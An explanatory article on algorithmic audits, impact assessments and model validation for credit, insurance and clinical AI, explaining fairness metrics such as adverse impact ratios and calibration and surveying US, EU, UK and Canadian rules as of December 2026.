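# Algorithmic audits and impact assessments of AI in finance and health

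## What audits and impact assessments are, and what they measure

Banks, insurers and hospitals use statistical and machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which patient a nurse should see first. An algorithmic audit checks such a system against stated criteria, using evidence about how the system behaves or how its makers built it. An impact assessment is a structured document, usually written before the system goes into use, that describes whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The word "audit" comes from accounting, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out that people now apply it to many quite different kinds of evaluation.

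When a woman applies to a bank for a loan, a credit model uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that she will default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above a cut-off. When a man is on a hospital ward after surgery, a deterioration model uses his pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the risk that he will soon need intensive care or die. The model alerts a nurse if the risk is above a cut-off.

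Either model may be wrong. The bank may refuse an applicant who would have repaid, or a patient may collapse without an alert. Some errors are unavoidable, but they may fall unevenly. The credit model may turn away good borrowers more often in one racial group than in another, or the deterioration model may miss a larger share of sick women than of sick men. The outcome a model is trained to predict may also be a poor choice. A bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so its model learns about default among past borrowers, not among everyone who applies. Transfers to intensive care depend partly on how many beds are free, so a model trained to predict them learns partly about bed availability. Staff may misuse a sound model, for example by applying a credit-card score to mortgages or treating a low deterioration score as permission to send a patient home. The applicant may never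 learn why the bank refused her, and the nurse may get an alert with no indication of what triggered it.

### Four kinds of check

The provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A software company that sells a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate is a provider, and the hospital that uses it is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

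| Check | When it happens | What it examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Usually before use, with updates when the system changes | The system's purpose, the people it touches, likely harms, planned safeguards | A written account, sometimes with a risk level |
| Conformity assessment | Before the provider sells the product or anyone uses it in the EU | Whether the product and its documentation meet the legal requirements | A declaration of conformity, sometimes with an outside body's certificate |
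| Model validation | Generally before first use, then at intervals | Design, data, assumptions, and performance against real outcomes | Findings on the model's errors, limits and proper use |
| Algorithmic audit | At any time, before or after deployment | The system's behaviour or construction, against stated criteria | A finding on each criterion |

An impact assessment and an audit can list the same harms, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits* distinguishes them in two ways: most proposals for impact assessments have the organisation assess itself, and an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. Canada's federal government, for example, requires its institutions to complete a questionnaire before putting an automated decision system into production. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counted 51 questions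 on risk and 34 on mitigation in it. Answering these questions does not involve running the model and counting its mistakes, though the Canadian rules also call for testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define audits more loosely, as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata, which includes checks that end without a verdict.

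Model validation is a banking term. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, divides validation into three components. Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the tests its developers ran. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in products, clients or markets that have degraded the model's performance. The guidance allows for a bank with an urgent business need to start using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime. It also warns that an accurate and well-built model can still carry high risk if the bank misapplies it, so misuse is also a concern for validators.

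The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed management decisions. This definition covers harm to loan applicants only indirectly. A credit model could be acceptable by this standard and still refuse creditworthy applicants in one group far more often than in another. US banks check for this separately, under fair lending law.

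European product law requires conformity assessment for medical devices and, under the EU's AI Act, for high-risk AI systems. The provider shows that the product meets the requirements for its declared purpose. A hospital that uses a deterioration score as a rule for discharging patients has gone outside that purpose, and the provider's documents contain little evidence about whether the new use is safe.

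### Who the auditor is

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes the convention of classifying audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty or someone it hires does the checking, as when a hospital tests a vendor's model before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the work specifically as an audit, typically against standards set beforehand.

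Sources define "second party" and "third party" differently, and much of the disagreement is about money. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts any contractor of the developer as a second party, including the "big four" accounting firms, and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contractual tie to the developer. Under the older convention, the same firms might well call themselves third parties, although *Outsider Oversight* adds that an auditor's pay may disqualify its work as external oversight. Readers of an audit report probably learn more from finding out who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication than from the label.

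Sources disagree about whether the work of journalists, academics and non-profit groups counts as auditing. *Outsider Oversight* says they play a critical role in exposing weaknesses in AI systems, but notes that by convention their work is not considered auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* agrees with the convention and would require auditors to have formal access to the system. *Addressing the regulatory gap* instead treats researchers and civil society as a vital part of any audit system. US law requires lenders to publish loan-level mortgage data to help identify discriminatory patterns, as Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Fair Lending Model*. Oddly, under the strict definition, a statistician who found such a pattern in the data would not have conducted an audit. The broad definition suits finance and health better, provided that the reader knows what access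 the auditor had.

Auditors within a firm also differ in how independent they are. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. A bank's validators are first-party auditors, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits* classifies their work as self-assessment, but a well-run bank keeps them separate from the developers. The bank's internal audit department is further removed from model development. It usually judges whether the validators' practices are rigorous rather than validating the models again.

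### What the auditor can see

Auditors with the least access see only documents, such as a completed questionnaire, a validation report or a model card (a short summary of a model's purpose and test results). Auditors with access only to outputs have records of the model's scores or decisions for real people, but did not choose which cases it was given.

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs, but nothing else. This allows a paired test, in which the auditor sends two inputs that are identical except for one characteristic and checks whether the output changes. The auditor can also build a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of the opaque one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also classifies observing scores as black-box access, but the two are worth distinguishing because an auditor who can only observe scores can't choose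 the inputs for a paired test.

With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also examining every component. Casper and colleagues describe many levels of grey-box access in between, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) rank access from least to most, starting with the model's prediction, then the raw score that produces it, then the neural network's hidden layers, one at a time from the output inward. An auditor also needs data (queries to send) and computing power, and in their experiments both mattered more than access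 for estimating a gap between groups.

Casper and colleagues use the term outside-the-box access for access to training data, source code, methodology, documentation and the results of internal tests. It is separate from white-box access, so an auditor who has only the model's weights cannot tell how the bank chose its training sample. Nor can the data and a description of the training procedure substitute for the model the bank used to refuse the applicant, because the same data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and it is the main reason why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that an informative audit almost always requires at least the ability to query the finished model.

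Firms resist giving auditors deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, which partly addresses this fear by letting auditors run any process on the model indirectly while preventing them from copying its parameters.

### Why a model may be opaque

Sometimes a model is too complex to understand by reading it. A traditional credit scorecard adds up points for a handful of characteristics, and anyone can follow the sum. A gradient-boosted model adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, and a neural network may have millions of weights. An auditor with white-box access can see all of these numbers but still can't tell from them why an applicant was refused a loan.

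Trade secrecy is a different obstacle, and it can hide even a quite simple model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology of a model it buys, but still treats validating vendor products as an important part of managing the risk. A company that uses a vendor's model may therefore know little more about how it works than the company's customers do. The law sometimes protects trade secrets directly. California's privacy statute, as quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, does not require a business to divulge them in its risk assessments.

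General-purpose models have added a third source of opacity. A hospital that uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes may have access to it only through the provider's interface, which accepts and returns text. The provider did not train the model for any single task and may change it without involving the hospital. The interface also hides how the system is divided into parts. As Casper and colleagues note, an auditor therefore cannot study the filters on inputs and outputs separately from the model itself. The Federal Reserve's guidance excludes generative AI (models that produce text or images) and agentic AI (models that carry out tasks in several steps) because they are novel and rapidly evolving, but the Federal Reserve still expects banks to govern them through their general risk management.

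A single product can have several of these obstacles, and they require different remedies. A contract clause or a regulator's order can require a company to disclose a trade secret, but disclosure does not make a complicated model understandable.

### Measures that need only scores or decisions

Fair lending tests use several methods, and none dominates. According to *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023), a guide by the consultancy Charles River Associates, most reviews compare average scores and score distributions across demographic groups, compute adverse impact ratios, check whether the model predicts equally well for each group, and compare it with alternative models. Some of these measures require only the model's scores or the bank's decisions, while others also require data on later outcomes, which is harder to obtain.

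A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. For any group of applicants,

approval rate = number approved ÷ number who applied

and the adverse impact ratio (AIR) compares two groups:

AIR = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

An adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 1 means that groups are selected at equal rates. The usual threshold is 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring, not from lending or medicine. The rule appears in 1978 guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the ban on workplace discrimination. In the current text, the EEOC (2024) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

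The rule is not a strict cutoff. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies a stricter reading, in which adverse impact requires both a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance. It also reports results corrected for testing many positions at once, since some of hundreds of comparisons will look unfair by chance. The ratio can also hide a large difference in refusal rates, a problem that significance tests don't fix. If a bank approves 96% of one group and 98% of another, the AIR is 0.98, well above 0.8, but the first group's refusal rate is double the second's.

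An auditor must also decide which stage of the process to measure. The EEOC looks first at the whole selection process and, if that shows no adverse impact, usually does not expect the employer to evaluate each component. A lending audit that took the same approach could miss a credit model that disadvantages one group if loan officers' later decisions offset the disadvantage.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) works on scores and needs no cut-off. In the definition given in Experian's *Fair Lending and Machine Learning Models*,

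SMD = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within the two groups, so an SMD of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by half that spread. Dividing by the spread lets an auditor compare models whose scores run on different scales. Goyal and colleagues use the demographic parity gap, which is the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups, without dividing by the spread.

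### Measures that also need outcomes

If the hospital knows which patients deteriorated, each patient falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are patients who had an alert and deteriorated, and false positives (FP) had an alert and stayed well. False negatives (FN) deteriorated without an alert, and true negatives (TN) had no alert and stayed well.

sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

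positive predictive value = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

Sensitivity, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged. The false positive rate is the share of stable patients whom it flagged. Positive predictive value, which is what a nurse experiences on a shift, is the share of alerts that were correct.

In lending, an auditor must specify which outcome counts as positive, because the model predicts default while the applicant hopes for approval. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) treats the favourable decision as positive and defines the equal opportunity difference as the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the privileged group's. For loans, that would mean comparing how often the bank approves people in each group who would repay. Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a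 lender can compute the difference for all applicants only by making assumptions about those it refused.

The measures can also conflict with one another. If p is the proportion of a group who experience the event, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

If a model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate for two groups but p differs between them, the formula gives different positive predictive values, unless the model raises no false alarms. An auditor who finds a model fair by one of these measures may therefore expect it to fail by another, and the choice of measure is partly a choice about whose errors matter. The formula also explains why alerts for rare events are so often false, even when the model has good sensitivity. When p is small, there are so many stable patients that even a low false positive rate can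 produce far more false alerts than true ones.

All of these figures depend on the cut-off. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a model across every possible cut-off:

AUC = probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case

An area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.5 means a model ranks people no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Lenders often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) for a similar purpose. Black and colleagues define KS as the maximum gap between the cumulative score distributions of people who defaulted and people who did not.

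Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(event | predicted risk = r) = r, for every r

so that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, one in five deteriorates. AUC is blind to this. Halve every predicted risk and the ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the AUC, while the hospital now believes its patients to be half as sick as they are. A model may also be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated for one group, which is why auditors check each group separately.

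### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, as when a bank refuses an applicant because of her race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. For example, a rule against lending to people who have moved house in the past year does not mention race, but it would be open to challenge if it excluded far more applicants of one race and did little to predict default.

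To test for disparate treatment, an auditor checks the model's inputs for protected characteristics and for proxies (variables so closely correlated with race or sex that they stand in for it), or runs paired tests on the outputs. To test for disparate impact, the auditor starts with group statistics such as the AIR and SMD. If the AIR is low, a lender may still show that business necessity justifies the rule. That defence weakens if there is a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Similarly, under the EEOC's guidelines for hiring tests, an employer choosing between two substantially equally valid procedures should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. The definition of an LDA doesn't specify how much less accurate a model can be and still serve the purpose "about as well".

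A lender needs some information about its applicants' race to calculate an AIR by race, and must then keep that information out of the lending decision.

The EEOC guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may soon be rescinded. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the agency's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. A proposal to rescind them then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would not remove employers' liability for disparate impact. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), from the law firm Constangy, notes that Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Plaintiffs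 could still bring claims using the same statistics. The calculation of the AIR doesn't depend on the guidelines either, but a lender that treats 0.8 as a safe harbour would be relying on a threshold that its own regulators never wrote.

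## What the rules for finance and health require

During 2026, US agencies withdrew or softened much of what they had written about checking models. The EU has passed more detailed requirements but postponed them until December 2027 for credit and insurance and August 2028 for medical devices. A US bank can be liable for the disparate impact of its mortgage model, but in some states it faces no such liability for the same disparity in its car loans.

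The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Who checks what | What the regulator may see | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank model guidance | Banks validate their own and vendors' models | The bank's records, during examinations | No, but regulators can act on unsafe practices |
| US examiner framework for AI | Examiners of national banks review AI, mainly generative and agentic | The same | It creates no duties for banks |
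| US credit discrimination law | Lenders must not discriminate intentionally; no set test | Lending records | Yes, but the federal rule no longer covers disparate impact |
| US housing law and some state lending laws | Lenders answer for disparate impact; no set test | Evidence in investigations and lawsuits | Yes |
| Colorado insurance law | Life, car and health insurers govern and test models that use outside consumer data | Compliance reports and supporting documents | Yes |
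| Model bulletin for state insurance regulators | Insurers run a written AI programme | Programme documents and test results | As guidance, in states that adopt it |
| New York insurance circular | Insurers test underwriting and pricing for discrimination | Test documentation | It interprets laws that bind |
| EU AI Act, credit and insurance | Providers assess themselves; deployers assess effects on rights | Documentation, data and sometimes source code | From 2 December 2027 |
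| EU rules for medical devices | Provider, usually with an outside certifier | Technical documentation | Device law now; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Canadian model guideline | Federally regulated banks and insurers manage model risk | The institution's records | From 1 May 2027 |
| US medical device law | Manufacturers submit evidence to the federal regulator | The submission | Yes, with exemptions |
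| US health discrimination rule | Hospitals and other federally funded bodies look for tools that use race, sex and similar inputs | Records in an investigation | Yes |

### Bank model guidance

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which charters and supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the three components of validation and the principle of effective challenge. A bank still checks its own models or hires someone to do it, and supervisors look at how well it has done so.

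The Federal Reserve states that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. A footnote still allows supervisors to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model therefore can't object simply because the guidance recommends validation, and has to connect the omission to a broken law or a danger to the bank.

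The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that uses unusually many or unusually complex models, or that does business outside traditional community banking. The guidance defines "model" narrowly, leaving out simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Software that applies a loan officer's rule of thumb, such as counting a recent house move against an applicant, might therefore not count as a model, even though it could exclude more applicants of one race than a complicated neural network does.

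Under the guidance, banks decide how rigorously to check each model within this scope according to its materiality, which combines its exposure (roughly, how much business depends on it) with its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material. This is sensible if the concern is the bank's solvency, but less reassuring for applicants, since a model can wrongly reject people whether the loan product is small or large.

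When a model is too opaque for a validator to usefully evaluate its theoretical construction, the Federal Reserve suggests measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. It also gives more weight to how rigorous a validation is than to how the bank's risk function is organised, so a bank does not need a separate validation department if its reviewers are expert, independent and influential enough.

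A bank can validate a vendor's model itself or hire an outside party to do it. Validation includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its outputs with real outcomes after purchase. If the vendor has customised the model, the bank should document and justify the adjustments. The guidance gives the bank no right to obtain the vendor's code or data, so what a validator can examine depends largely on the contract.

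The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the same guidance to national banks, also rescinded several older documents. One was a 1997 examination guide to credit scoring models, with an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. The new guidance does not discuss fair lending. The bulletin cited an earlier clarification that community banks need not validate their models every year. It also announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the guidance excludes.

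### The examiner framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled that gap with a framework for its own examiners. The framework's title refers to "super intelligence", which the OCC uses for the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. This definition comes from a presidential executive order published in October and is broader than the phrase's usual meaning of machines far more capable than people. It covers customer-service chatbots and credit models, although the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

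The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that collects an applicant's documents and recommends whether to lend. An examiner might look at what the bank permits the agent to do and what would happen if it were wrong. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human control that the examiner could find. A loan officer "in the loop" approves each recommendation before the bank acts on it, while one "on the loop" watches the agent at work and can step in. The examiner might then ask who is accountable for the agent, how the bank would keep lending if the agent failed, and what evidence shows that the controls work.

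The OCC bases the strength of these controls on the consequences of failure, not on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The consequences of failure are a better guide to where harm may occur than model complexity, and using them would cover some of the simple software that the April guidance leaves out.

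The OCC's framework for examining banks' use of super intelligence gives banks no new duties. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The agency describes the framework as a resource for examiners, who should adapt their work to the materiality of each use and the size of each bank. It plans to update the framework regularly. It also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

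Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. Evan LeFlore, its director of AI policy, asked how a bank's processes could be credible if it cannot explain why a model refused someone, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). His colleague Phillip Basil objected that the OCC had left out a basic principle of supervision, that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He also found the document inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The week before, the group had called for an explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

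The criticism is partly right. The framework does acknowledge opacity. In Morrison Foerster's summary, explainability is one factor in classifying a use, and the compliance component includes a warning that AI can make an outcome harder to explain. On boards, the summary says only that they and senior management "may" set an appetite for AI risk and assign responsibilities. This is hard to reconcile with the OCC's statement that banks are not required to define a separate AI risk appetite, and it may be what Basil had in mind. The stronger protection on explanations comes from federal credit law, not the framework. That law already requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific reasons, even when they use a complex model.

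OCC examiners have broad legal authority to inspect a national bank's affairs, so they are usually limited more by their instructions than by access. In 2025 the agency told examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact and removed references to it from their fair lending handbook (OCC, 2025). An examiner may therefore have the data to compute an adverse impact ratio but no instruction to do so. Examination findings are also generally confidential, so applicants and outside researchers don't learn them.

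### Credit discrimination after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbade lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of certain consumer rights. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent consumers, quotes the official commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). Under that commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that could not be met as well by less disparate means. This gave lenders a legal reason to calculate adverse impact ratios and to look for less discriminatory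 alternatives.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B for most lenders, removed the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the test. Lenders remain liable for disparate treatment. This includes using neutral criteria as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied the criteria intending to favour or disfavour people by a protected characteristic.

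The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues mainly from the wording of the statute. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It reasoned that a discrimination law should cover such claims if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB finds no reference to consequences in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The regulators who adopted the effects test in 1977 had relied solely on congressional reports, which the CFPB considers too weak to outweigh the text.

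The CFPB also gave policy reasons. It was concerned that lenders trying to avoid liability would consider race or sex when designing their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent, and that uncertainty about effects on protected groups would deter cheaper or more innovative lending. It questioned whether disparate impact liability is constitutional for some groups but did not decide. An April 2025 executive order had already directed federal agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible.

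Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many opponents argued that disparate impact had become more important as AI spread through lending, because a complex model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Industry supporters replied that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people and to find policies that needlessly exclude them. Lenders do have that incentive, but they may not discover their mistakes because they have no repayment records for the creditworthy people they refused.

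NCLC disputes the CFPB's reading of the law. It points out that eight federal agencies jointly accepted disparate impact claims under the Act in 1994, and that Congress amended the Act several times without ruling them out. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments also named *Griggs*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that established disparate impact in employment law, as a guide for applying the Act. The CFPB probably has the better case on the text alone, because the employment provision in *Griggs* covers practices that "adversely affect" workers, and the credit statute has no similar phrase. But the Senate report gives the CFPB's opponents unusually direct evidence of what Congress intended in 1976, so much depends on how far a court is willing to look beyond the text.

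The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026, but the court will not rule soon. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical testing for discrimination, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority, misread the statute and failed to follow the required procedure. According to NCLC, their complaints include a comment period of only 32 days and an inadequate analysis of costs and benefits. The National Fair Housing Alliance also warns that the change increases the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms.

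The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the parties will file their last briefs on 12 January 2027, the loser is likely to appeal, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. Until a court sets the rule aside, Regulation B applies without the effects test. However, courts don't have to defer to the agency's interpretation. Private plaintiffs can still argue that the statute itself permits disparate impact claims, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes.

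Other laws still bind lenders. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, so disparate impact claims remain available for those. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's interpretation of the statute. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law matters most. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises lenders, cites New York and Illinois as states whose courts and agencies have allowed disparate impact claims over credit. New York's financial regulator sent lenders a letter on the day the CFPB published its rule, reminding them that such claims remain possible. Twenty-one state attorneys general had opposed the rule. Greenberg Traurig advises lenders that operate in several states to keep monitoring.

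The same federal rule narrowed a separate ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban used to cover "acts or practices", which was broad enough to include ad targeting. It now covers only statements, in words or images, that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. NCLC predicts that lenders will use digital advertising to show their best loans to some groups and not others. An audit of a credit model would miss this because the applicant data excludes people who never saw the offer.

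The rule changes what an auditor can prove with a statistical disparity. Suppose an auditor finds that a car lender's model approves far fewer Black applicants, and that postcode drives the difference. Before July 2026, federal law would have required the lender to justify using postcode. Now the auditor would need evidence that someone chose or used postcode to disadvantage Black applicants, which is more likely to be in design documents and emails than in the model's outputs. In New York, the statistics could still support a claim.

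### Insurance and the states

State regulators supervise most US insurance, and Colorado has gone furthest in regulating insurers' models. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Insurers use this data, such as credit history, shopping habits or social media activity, to supplement applications. The state's insurance division applied detailed rules to life insurers in 2023 and extended them to health and private car insurers in 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of these data sources and models, document how they test for unfair discrimination and how they respond to the results, and report their compliance to the division.

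The governance rules give insurers considerable freedom in choosing a test. A 2023 draft regulation for life insurance was more prescriptive. Insurers don't usually ask applicants' race, so the draft would have had them estimate it from names and addresses. They would then have checked whether approval rates differed significantly between groups after allowing for certain legitimate factors. A difference of five percentage points or more would have led to further testing to find which variables were responsible. Such a threshold is easier to enforce than a general duty to test, but errors in the estimates of race affect the result.

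The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It has no legal force in a state until that state's regulator issues it, and more than twenty had done so by the end of 2025. Even then, it mostly explains how existing laws against unfair practices apply to AI. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, test for errors and bias, and seek contracts that let them audit vendors and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. Regulators may ask for documentation of all this in an investigation or examination. The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of standard questions about how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, and what data its high-risk systems use. States began to pilot the tool in 2026. Standard questions would let regulators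 compare insurers, though the answers would still be self-reported.

New York's insurance regulator was more specific about statistics in a circular letter of July 2024. An insurer should first assess whether its underwriting or pricing has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it should establish whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory alternative. The regulator suggests measures such as adverse impact ratios and standardized mean differences, and expects insurers to test before use, regularly afterwards, and whenever they make a material change. The letter interprets existing insurance law and creates no separate offence, but an insurer that ignored it would have difficulty justifying that to the regulator.

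Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required many deployers of high-risk systems across the economy, including in lending and health care, to carry out impact assessments covering the risk of discrimination. The legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026, then repealed the general requirement in May 2026, before it took effect. The state's separate rules for insurers remain. New York City has required bias audits of certain hiring tools since 2023.

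### The EU, the UK and Canada

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, and most of its duties apply to them. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does.

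For credit and insurance, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without needing an outside body's approval. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against requirements such as those on training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and then signs a declaration. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider, so it assesses its own model. National authorities, which for banks will usually be the existing financial supervisors, may examine the result afterwards. They may demand documentation and data, and also source code if other ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient.

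Article 27 also requires banks and insurers that deploy these systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the results. The same duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most other listed systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the start date for these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so in December 2026 the AI Act does not yet require a European bank to complete either assessment.

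In the meantime, European data protection law already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, including extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people. It also restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so the agency can't avoid these restrictions merely because a bank makes the final choice.

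Medical devices follow a different procedure. EU device law places software in a higher class the more harm a wrong decision could cause, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into a class that needs review by a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to certify products. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which would make it a second-party auditor by some of the definitions above, although the state supervises its work. A deterioration model sold to hospitals would normally go through such a review today. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that procedure rather than creating a second one, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. They may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law so that most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements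 would not apply directly to medical devices.

The UK has no equivalent statute. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has declined to write rules specifically for AI and relies on its general ones. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its rules on senior managers make named people accountable for parts of the business, but neither prescribes a test for a credit model.

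Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all kinds of models at federally regulated institutions, expressly including AI and machine learning. Unlike the US guidance, it has no asset threshold, but it lets institutions scale their efforts to their size and risk.

### Health care in the United States

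The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device. The manufacturer tests the product and the FDA examines the evidence, usually to decide whether the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A product with no such predecessor may need a fuller review. Manufacturers can submit a plan for future changes to a model, and if the FDA approves it, they can make those changes without returning to the agency each time. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, many for reading medical images.

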